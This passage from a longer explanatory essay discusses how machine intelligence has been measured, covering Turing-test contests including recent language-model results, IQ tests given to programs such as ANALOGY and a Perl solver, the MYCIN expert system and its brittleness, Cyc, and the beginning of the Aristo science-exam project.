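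Three judges mistook a woman who talked about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because she knew too much. In Discover (1992), Douglas Lenat, co-author of the Knowledge Principle, dismissed the contest, saying the more one restricts the questions, "the harder it is to tell if something is actually intelligent." Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, later proposed replacing the Turing test with questions that can't be evaded.

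In 1995 the organizers lifted the restrictions and chose judges from the computer industry, and Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse. Because both changes were made at once, it is hard to say which mattered more. One entrant, Thomas Whalen, had prepared for open questions by inventing a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so had an excuse for not knowing about books, newspapers or prime-time television. He still lost to Weintraub, which he blamed on his refusal to use non sequiturs. The contest ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

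By then a program called Eugene Goostman had supposedly passed the test elsewhere. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the program, which played a 13-year-old boy, had convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but that his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The boy was also supposed to be Ukrainian, and Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported criticism that this character masked odd responses.

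The pass mark was also doubtful. The Reading contest required a program to fool more than 30% of judges, so Goostman would have failed if one of the ten judges it fooled had decided differently. The figure comes from Turing's prediction that, by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. By Turing's criterion, a machine does well if the interrogator goes wrong as often with it as in a game where a man pretends to be a woman.

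### ELIZA against language models

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the results of a test that was much harder to evade. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer replication. Each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games, taking turns as interrogators and as the humans being questioned. Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

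The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

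A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, but so would any program if the interrogators were just guessing. The test included ELIZA to rule out guessing. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators could recognize a weak program, so the 50-point gap between it and the best model reflects a real difference in how well the two imitated people.

Knowledge alone does not explain that difference. GPT-4.5's score fell by half without the persona, although its training was the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s script with far less information to draw on. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Verdicts that treated a lack of knowledge as a sign of a human were among the most accurate, so a language model now has to pretend not to know things,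 whereas Weizenbaum had to give ELIZA an excuse for its real ignorance.

Jones and Bergen accept that style helped the models, but argue that tricks alone could not be enough, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the other window. This is a good answer to the kind of evasion that worked for Goostman, but it doesn't show that the models were indistinguishable from people. If GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time. The interrogators were evidently responding to real differences but drawing the wrong conclusions from them. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others, and concede that the human participants might have done as well as the model if told to play the same character.

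In a later test in Finnish, colloquial language misled the judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, and the test included no weak program like ELIZA to check whether the judges could spot one. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 rounds, they cited colloquial language as evidence of a human, and they were right in only 2.

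Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate the quality of the imitation from the skill of the judge. They showed judges pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as typos, punctuation and length identified the human answer about 92% of the time. Human judges did only modestly better than chance, and GPT-5 did much better than they did when it acted as the judge. Although these were single written answers rather than conversations, most people failed to use the surface cues available to them.

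## IQ tests: Evans's ANALOGY and a 960-line program that scored about average

A program has less room to evade questions on an IQ test than in a conversation, because each item has a right answer. Test designers try the questions on a large sample of people and scale the scores so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, so people think they already know how to interpret a program's score. ANALOGY and a student project in Perl, written forty years apart, did about as well as ordinary people on some of these questions but could do little else.

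### How ANALOGY chose an answer

Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY for his 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT. It solved items of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?", many of them from tests for students applying to college. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, works through an item with these figures:

| Figure | What it shows |
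|---|---|
| A | A dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle |
| B | The rectangle to the left of the triangle, and no dot |
| C | A dot above a closed shape, with a Z inside the shape |
| Answer 1 | The same as C |
| Answer 2 | The Z to the left of the shape, and no dot |
| Answer 3 | The Z inside the shape, and no dot |
| Answer 4 | The dot above the shape, and no Z |
| Answer 5 | Only the Z |

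ANALOGY reaches its answer in five steps:

1. **Describing the figures.** A person types in each figure as a list of lines, arcs and coordinates. The program separates the figure into connected parts and works out which are inside, above or to the left of others. To test whether one part is inside another, it draws a line from the first part to the edge of the picture and counts how often the line crosses the second. An odd number means "inside". It also finds which parts would match if it turned, resized or reflected them.
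2. **Forming a rule.** The program pairs the parts of A with the parts of B that match them and records what changed. Here the dot above the other two parts disappears, and the rectangle moves from inside the triangle to its left.
3. **Counting parts.** Going from A to B removes one part and keeps two. Answer 1 would remove nothing from C and answer 5 would remove two parts, so the program rejects both.
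4. **Weakening the rule.** The rule mentions a rectangle and a triangle, and C has neither. For each remaining answer, the program deletes whatever doesn't hold for both changes, A to B and C to that answer. For answer 2 it only has to delete the shapes of the two parts that stay. For answer 3 it must also delete "to the left", because the Z is still inside.
5. **Ranking.** The program can pair the parts of A and C in two ways, which gives six weakened rules for the three answers. It scores each by how much detail is left and picks the strongest. In this case that is answer 2, which everyone Evans had consulted also chose.

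The program needs to rank the rules because a rule with enough deletions fits almost anything. If two rules tie for first place, it tries another method, such as replacing "above" with "left" throughout, so that it can match a vertical change with a horizontal one.

The answer also depends on the options. In a simpler item, A is a triangle inside a larger triangle, B is the larger triangle alone, and C is a square inside a circle. ANALOGY chose a large circle. When Evans replaced that option with a large square and ran the problem again, the program chose the square, using a new rule in which the outer shape disappears and the inner one grows. Many people would probably do the same, because they know that a test item is supposed to have one right answer.

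### What ANALOGY knew

Evans describes the second half of the program, which forms and ranks the rules, as "subject-matter free". This half does not use the meanings of words like "inside" or "left". Replacing "inside" with a nonsense word in every description would not change the basic method's answer.

ANALOGY is only partly a case of the Ignorance Principle, because the first half of the program contains real geometry and calculates the relations that the items are about. Shuffling the options or redrawing the figures at another size would not defeat it, as rewording defeats "choose the longest option". Minsky and Papert point out that a child who has to justify an answer gives a reason much like the program's rule, for example that you move the big figure down in both cases. They considered ANALOGY a serious theory of this kind of thinking, though they admitted that it handled only one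 kind of problem and did not improve with experience.

They also say it performed about as well as fifteen-year-olds, which is a generous reading of the evidence. Evans never gave the program a complete test. He estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 items on tests where the median student got 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth. Tomai, Lovett and colleagues (2005), in *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, add that half of Evans's published examples skipped the geometric half of the program because of its limitations. For those examples, a person wrote out by hand the parts and relations that the fifteen-year-olds had to find by looking at the pictures.

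### A program with twelve IQ scores

The second program was a third-year undergraduate project at Monash University in Australia and took about a quarter of a semester. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It consisted of about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words.

Sanghi and Dowe noticed that IQ tests reuse a few types of question. Their program looks for keywords to identify the type, then runs a routine written for it. For example, it treats a question as a sequence question if it contains "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series". It can then distinguish number sequences from letter sequences by checking whether the sequence contains only digits and separators.

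For number sequences it has a list of familiar patterns to check. One of the items it could solve is 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, ?, which works out like this:

- The differences are 2, 4, 8 and 16. They aren't equal, so this is not an arithmetic progression.
- The first two ratios are 5/3 and 9/5. They aren't equal either, so it is not a geometric progression.
- In a mixture of the two, each number is the previous one times *m*, plus *c*. The first three numbers require 3*m* + *c* = 5 and 5*m* + *c* = 9, so *m* is 2 and *c* is −1.
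- This rule also turns 9 into 17 and 17 into 33, so the next number is 65.

Another routine finds missing parts of words. To find two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", the program searches its word list for an ending that works for all three, such as "de", which gives "made", "fade" and "charade". It has no information about what these words mean.

It had no routines for number matrices, directions, comparisons, pictures, codes or finding the odd one out. When it couldn't handle a multiple-choice question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average result of guessing. They report these scores:

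| Program's score | Test | Average for people |
|---|---|---|
| 112.5 | Eysenck 7 | 90–110 |
| 110 | Eysenck 8 | 90–110 |
| 108 | A.C.E. | 100 |
| 107.5 | Eysenck 1, 2 and 5 | 90–110 |
| 103.25 | Eysenck 4 | 90–110 |
| 101 | Eysenck 3 | 90–110 |
| 95 | Eysenck 6 | 90–110 |
| 84 | Testedich.de | 100 |
| 60 | Norwegian online test | 100 |
| 59 | I.Q. Test Labs | 80–120 |

The program's mean score of 96.27 depends heavily on the choice of tests. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the twelve tests, and the program averages about 105.5 on those and under 78 on the other four. If the Eysenck tests counted as a single test, the mean would be about 83. Sanghi and Dowe attribute the spread to content, because the program did well on tests heavy in mathematics and patterns and badly on those that needed general knowledge and language.

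Someone also reformatted most of the questions before typing them in, changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt", for instance. A person therefore did part of the reading, as with Bobrow's paraphrases for STUDENT. Sanghi and Dowe reply that a better parser could do this work and that routines for more question types would raise the scores. Both claims seem right, but even with these changes the program would know very little.

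### What the score discredits

Sanghi and Dowe write that some people might conclude that the program is intelligent. They develop another possible conclusion, that an IQ test is easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The examiner reads out a fixed list of questions regardless of the answers, whereas a good interrogator in Turing's test can follow up on them.

A person who can continue the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 can almost certainly work out how far you are from home if you walk three blocks east, turn right and walk four more. (The answer is five blocks.) The 960-line program scored 107.5 on several tests but couldn't attempt this question. So a score of 107.5 supports predictions about a person that it doesn't support about the program.

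The program scored 60 on the Norwegian test, so one could argue that this discredits only the tests it did well on, and that better questions might solve the problem. Douglas Detterman, a psychologist at the journal *Intelligence*, proposed something like this in February 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to have the journal's editorial board and other intelligence researchers put together a unique set of tests and give Watson a real IQ score. The challenge had two levels, and programmers could see the types of test in advance only at the first. Detterman said that only a computer that passed the second "could be said to be truly intelligent". He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

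Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied in the same journal that somebody had already done so in 2003. They conceded that the Perl program might qualify only for the first level, although it had passed tests it had not seen before. They also credit it with filling gaps in the middle of a sequence, which the 2003 paper lists as not yet implemented. They had no doubt that Detterman's colleagues could find questions that an average person could answer and the program could not, but they argued that programmers would then improve the program and the psychologists would have to find new questions.

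They compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA works because people can read the letters and current software can't, and nobody thinks reading them takes much intelligence. IQ items picked because machines fail them would likewise separate people from that year's machines without measuring how intelligent either was.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were a better yardstick than chess or *Jeopardy!*, but they openly acknowledged that the Perl program had damaged their own work. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo had helped design the C-test, a set of sequence problems whose difficulty is defined mathematically and depends roughly on the length of the shortest computer program that generates the sequence. People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, which seemed promising, but the Perl program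 then did slightly better on it than people did.

### Valid for people, invalid for programs

The C-test result makes sense given why IQ tests work for people. Psychologists use number sequences because people who are good at them also tend to be good at vocabulary, mental rotation and many other things. The statistical factor that summarizes this tendency is called *g*, and an item's *g loading* is its correlation with that factor. A few items with high *g* loadings can therefore stand in for many abilities that the test leaves out.

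These correlations hold for people and can differ in another population. Completing sequences has a high *g* loading in people, yet a few hundred lines of code can do it. Reading distorted letters was hard for machines in 2012, although its loading in people is presumably low, since they do it without thinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that one could even write a program that fails all the easy items and solves the hard ones. Researchers could not simply measure the correlations again for machines, because there is no obvious population to sample. A machine can be anything a programmer is able to write, so "average machine" has no clear meaning.

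Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the requirement more formally. In a simple model, a test-taker's score on item *i* is

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

where *ξ* is the hidden ability, *λᵢ* is how strongly the item reflects it, *αᵢ* is a constant for the item and *εᵢ* is noise. The test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. For that, *αᵢ*, *λᵢ* and the noise must be the same in both. Without invariance, equal scores in the two groups need not mean equal ability. Sühr and colleagues compare an IQ score for a language model to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot was dead. School examinations, which AI researchers have also given to programs, raise the same problem.

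Their demonstration concerns personality questionnaires, so it doesn't prove that IQ tests fail for language models. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who interprets a model's score the way they would a person's. They accept that a test can still be useful for ranking models, provided people treat the result as a ranking.

### Thirty programs that take intelligence tests

Many programs besides ANALOGY and the Perl program have taken intelligence tests. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017) reviewed every such program they could find, about thirty. Interest in them lapsed for some twenty years after the 1960s, and half of the thirty had appeared since 2011. Some researchers wanted to model human thinking, while others wanted to test an AI technique or learn what the tests measure. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina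 Schimanski had argued in 2003, the year of the Perl program, that AI should be defined as passing psychological tests.

Very few of the programs handled more than one kind of test, and many had much of the solution built in. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn in their survey that adding more kinds of question won't fix this if researchers respond with a "big switch", a small program that identifies each problem and passes it to a specialized routine. The Perl program worked this way. To make intelligence tests useful for AI, they recommend software that generates new problems, including new kinds, so that nobody can prepare a routine for each.

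The work by Tomai and colleagues is a partial exception to the pattern. They tested software they had already built for other purposes on Evans's twenty problems. One part interpreted sketches, and another matched any two structured descriptions. The software agreed with ANALOGY on eighteen problems and solved one that ANALOGY had missed. On the last, it gave a different answer, which they argue is equally good. General tools could therefore do what Evans had needed a special program for, although a person still drew the figures and decided which lines made up each object.

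### IQ scores for language models

The survey's main complaint doesn't apply to language models, because they are not specialized in this way. The usual worry about them is their training data. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence tests have no validity for machines, because the training data include many similar tests and a machine could score high by memorizing them.

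The website Tracking AI tries to check for this by giving models two tests, a public one from Mensa Norway and one that it has never published. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. One would expect a 20-point gap if o3 had seen the public questions, but the unpublished ones may also be harder.

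Scores on both have risen since. CryptoSlate reported 150 on the public test for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026. In July the Taiwanese news site ETtoday (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished questions, with Claude 5 Fable next at 130. Memorized answers can't easily explain the scores on unpublished questions. But the types of question are still known, and the Perl program also scored above 100 on questions it had never seen. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that training data are now so large that it is very hard to rule out a close overlap with the content of IQ tests. If they do overlap, a model trained on more data could score higher without being more intelligent.

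A better check is whether a model's score predicts what the same score would predict in a person. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, gave 21 models 1,391 visual puzzles of the kinds found in IQ tests, some with abstract shapes and others with images of real objects. Twenty adults attempted a sample of 300 puzzles with no time limit. The table shows the percentage correct for the adults and for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the versions that had scored 136.

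| Type of puzzle | People, abstract | GPT-5.6 Sol, abstract | People, real objects | GPT-5.6 Sol, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualization | 85.0 | 44.8 | 96.7 | 55.0 |
| Figure rotation | 93.3 | 84.8 | 98.3 | 35.1 |
| Matrix prediction | 88.3 | 80.1 | 96.7 | 80.1 |
| Odd one out | 91.7 | 65.1 | 98.3 | 79.9 |
| Sequence completion | 93.3 | 79.7 | 98.3 | 85.0 |

Fewer than one person in a hundred has an IQ of 136 or more. Such a person would be very unlikely to do worse than twenty volunteers on every type of puzzle, let alone to solve 85% of rotation puzzles with abstract shapes but only 35% with pictures of objects. The two sets of rotation puzzles don't match item by item, so one may be harder, but people found the puzzles with pictures slightly easier. Other models had different weak points. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well on both kinds of rotation puzzle but solved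 only 27.8% of the abstract sequences.

The models struggle partly because they handle images poorly. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues let o3 run code to crop, zoom and rotate the pictures, its score on rotating real objects rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. But on a subset of 209 puzzles where the strongest models also had to describe what they saw, they still got about 9 to 12% of the answers wrong when the description was right. Evans's hand-coded figures would have removed the difficulty with images, but not these remaining errors.

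AI systems can do well on some abstract visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 tests them on puzzles they have not seen before. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 91.25% on its private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. But the entrants had built or adapted their systems for this contest, so their scores, like the Perl program's, are a poor guide to performance on a different kind of test.

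## MYCIN: what changed when programs were given knowledge

Starting in 1965, a group at Stanford University took the opposite approach to the builders of STUDENT and ELIZA. They chose a narrow subject, questioned its experts at length and put the experts' knowledge into a program. Such programs came to be called expert systems. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections in the 1970s.

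### The Knowledge Principle and its evidence

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the general lesson from two decades of such work. In their full statement of the Knowledge Principle, a highly competent system is competent "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They count facts, methods, models and rules of thumb as knowledge. The controversial words are "primarily" and "specific", since hardly anyone would deny that a program needs some knowledge. They claim that knowledge matters more than clever reasoning, and that most of it loses its power when generalized beyond its own field.

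Their main evidence was Dendral, the Stanford group's first expert system, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory readings. The table shows how many structures it had to consider for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N as its builders added knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each kind of atom forms | 14,715,814 |
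| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) readings | 1 |

Achieving the same reduction by brute force would require a machine 43 million times faster. The table slightly overstates the contribution of knowledge, though. The last step cuts about a million structures to one, by far the largest proportional drop, and its NMR rules are useless without NMR readings, so part of the reduction is due to new data.

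Lenat and Feigenbaum also pointed out that MYCIN and other successful expert systems had very simple reasoning components, so their power must have come from somewhere else. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. They conceded that faster search might work instead when the target is fixed, such as beating every human at chess.

They also argued that so many researchers had missed the principle because most AI research overpowered very small problems with machinery, so a program could "succeed" with very little knowledge.

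### One rule in MYCIN

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version of MYCIN with 200 rules. By 1978 the program had almost 500. One rule is that if a bacterium is Gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain dye), is rod-shaped and grows in oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The strength of this evidence is 0.8. MYCIN attaches such a number, called a *certainty factor*, to every rule and every conclusion. It runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the program has certainty factors of 1.0 for the dye result, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for growth in oxygen:

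1. All three are above 0.2, the level at which MYCIN treats a condition as true, so the rule applies.
2. The lowest of the three, 0.6, becomes the certainty of the conditions as a whole.
3. MYCIN multiplies this by the strength of the rule. The conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
4. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two values *X* and *Y* as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*). A second value of 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.74.

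These numbers are not probabilities, though they look like them. The project's retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, concedes that the attempt to justify them by probability theory was flawed. In practice, each number combined how likely a conclusion was with how dangerous it would be to ignore it. The exact values mattered little, and the experts needed only four or five degrees of strength.

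MYCIN chooses which rules to try by *backward chaining*, starting from the goal and working back to the facts it needs. The goal is to decide on a treatment, which requires knowing whether any organism needs treating. One rule makes this depend on whether the organism is causing significant disease. According to another, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. MYCIN has no rule for working out where the sample came from, so it asks the doctor.

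When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Van Melle (1978) explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that doctors could also ask questions in simple English, which the program handled by looking for keywords. MYCIN therefore used ELIZA's technique to interpret these questions, but its medical conclusions didn't depend on it.

### Ten patients and eight judges

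An early test of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the specialists who judged its advice knew it came from a program and disagreed with each other about the best treatments. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) report a better test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of infectious meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The cases had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

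MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every patient from a written summary. The human prescribers could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient actually received counted as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable, without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

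| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases that most judges accepted (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
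| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

A prescription counted in the middle column if at least five of the eight judges accepted it. Disagreement among the judges partly explains the low scores. In one of its three failures, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the judges, while the other four wanted to add a second drug.

The last column would be a poor test by itself because a prescriber could easily do well on it by giving several broad-acting drugs every time. The doctors who had treated the patients tended to do this. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more selectively and still missed nothing.

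The table suggests that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists, which is an impressive result for a program, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than every doctor. MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80 and tied with the actual treatment on majority approval. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising given the student's score.

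MYCIN also got this score without shortcuts like STUDENT's, since it had no answer options to compare and no textbook phrases to exploit. Its rules connected findings to bacteria and bacteria to drugs, as the specialists' own knowledge did. However, a person still had to read the summaries and put them into single words and standard phrases for the program.

Every patient in the test had infectious meningitis, which the team had extended MYCIN to cover. This is reasonable for measuring how well a program chooses drugs for meningitis, but no number of meningitis cases could show what MYCIN would do with a patient whose problem lay outside its rules.

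### Cholera

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, described such a case in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When MYCIN is told that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The tetracycline would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

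The advice follows from the rules, which match drugs to bacteria. MYCIN had no representation of what happens to a patient over time. A later part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, explains that the program could not predict the effects of the treatments it recommended, say when a patient might go home or answer a question like "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. To give the right advice for cholera, MYCIN would have had to represent two simultaneous processes, the drug killing the bacteria and the body losing fluid. McCarthy considered representing such processes an unsolved problem for AI in general.

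McCarthy also complained that MYCIN lacked the knowledge that bacteria are organisms. The word "organism" appears in many of its questions, but only as a label. The program could reason about a bacterium's shape and the drugs that kill it, but had no information that bacteria are living things that reproduce. It also lacked the concepts of illness, death, doctors and hospitals.

He called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognize their own limitations. The second fault causes the harm in the cholera case. When a user typed the name of a bacterium missing from its list, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response", which at least warned the user that something was wrong. The cholera bacterium was evidently on the list, so the consultation ran normally and ended in a confident recommendation. Bobrow, who wrote STUDENT and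 was by now a critic of expert systems, noticed the same weakness. He, Mittal and Stefik write in *Expert Systems* (1986) that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops.

One defence of MYCIN is that it was built for meningitis and infections of the blood, and that any doctor knows to replace a cholera patient's fluids. McCarthy largely accepted this. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he agreed that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense, and said it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed any of its own. That seems right, but it means that the 1979 score, which reflects the specialists' approval, applies to MYCIN when used by someone who already knows which patients it is suitable for. Unlike a Stanford specialist who prescribes well for meningitis, a program with the same score can't be trusted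 not to treat cholera with tetracycline alone.

Adding a rule about fluids would fix the cholera case but not the next unforeseen one. McCarthy also doubted that if-then rules were the right form for everyday knowledge. A rule ties a fact to one use, whereas people can use the fact that colliding objects make a noise to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why a dog barked.

MYCIN's builders also found that its rules took the same form whether they recorded a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness), a definition (all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods) or a mere correlation (meningococcal outbreaks go with crowded housing). A program that can't distinguish these can't judge which rules will still hold when circumstances change. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, argues that the links from data to diagnosis can be justified only by the underlying models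 of disease, which the rules leave out. So when a user typed "why", MYCIN showed a rule but not the medical reason for it.

MYCIN was never used to treat patients on a ward. The team planned a hospital trial but never ran it, and stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978.

### The Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum knew about brittleness and thought that more knowledge, of a different kind, would fix it. Their Breadth Hypothesis holds that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often also requires the ability to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

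An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, think of leaks in water pipes, or switch the thing off and on, but an expert system has nothing to fall back on. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. In another example, somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine. People can see that the machine can still handle large parts, though small ones might fall through, but a typical scheduling program has no description of the base.

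They called this a hypothesis because there was less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle, and most of that evidence consisted of failures. Programs for understanding language needed new facts with every new page of text. Lenat's discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, had stalled, which he blamed on how little knowledge they started with. These failures are consistent with a lack of general knowledge, but they don't show that supplying it would be enough.

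### Cyc

Finding out required supplying the knowledge, which Lenat had begun to do in 1984 with the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering mainly what the writer had assumed readers already knew. For a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, they would record that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal, and then the general rule that commercial products are worth more than what goes into them.

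Lenat and Feigenbaum expected this to take about ten years, 200 person-years of work and $50 million, for a store of under a million "frames" (descriptions of concepts). They based that number partly on Minsky's estimate that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to 800,000 over 200,000 hours. They expected that, with that much knowledge, the program would learn faster by reading than by hand entry and would later make its own discoveries. They thought it might reach human breadth and depth of knowledge by the end of the century.

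Lenat acknowledged that success was unlikely. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him on the value of taking "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". Some of his critics thought his approach was a dead end, and others objected to his trying it before anyone had worked out the theory.

The century ended without such a program. Lenat moved the project to a company, Cycorp, in 1994 and led it until his death in 2023. By then Cyc had grown to tens of millions of statements, but it had never reached the point where reading would replace most of the work by hand. This counts heavily against the timetable and against the assumption that a million hand-written concepts would be enough for learning to take over. It doesn't refute the Breadth Hypothesis, since Cyc might have had too little knowledge or the wrong kind.

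In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who hoped to avoid the labour of entering knowledge. Large neural networks trained on text later acquired very broad knowledge without anyone writing it down fact by fact. So Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong about how a program would have to get its knowledge, but the success of those networks does not show that a program can do without knowledge.

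## Aristo and the school science examination

In 2014 the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft, began work on Aristo, a program that would answer school science questions. Aristo got most of its knowledge from existing text, whereas Cyc's builders had entered its knowledge by hand. The institute also proposed school science tests as a general measure of machine intelligence. By 2019 Aristo scored above 90% on part of New York's eighth-grade science exam.

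### The case for school tests

Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, explain why the institute chose school exams. They thought the Turing test was a poor measure and wanted a test that produced a score, ranged from easy to very hard, and resisted tricks. New York's Regents exams, which the state sets for its schools, seemed suitable. Some questions require only knowing a definition, such as that erosion is the movement of soil by wind or water. Others require several facts about the world. To decide whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be best for a roller-skate race, a student has to know that skating works best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

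Programs had to take the questions exactly as written, which ruled out paraphrasing them as Bobrow did for STUDENT. Clark and Etzioni accepted that a web search or simple word statistics would answer some questions, but expected the questions to be too varied for any simple shortcut to answer them all. They were right, but a shortcut could still answer more than half.

### The contest

In October 2015 the institute opened a four-month contest for programs that could answer eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, the institute's account of the contest, reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. To stop people from answering by hand, the organizers hid 2,583 real questions among almost 19,000 fake ones.

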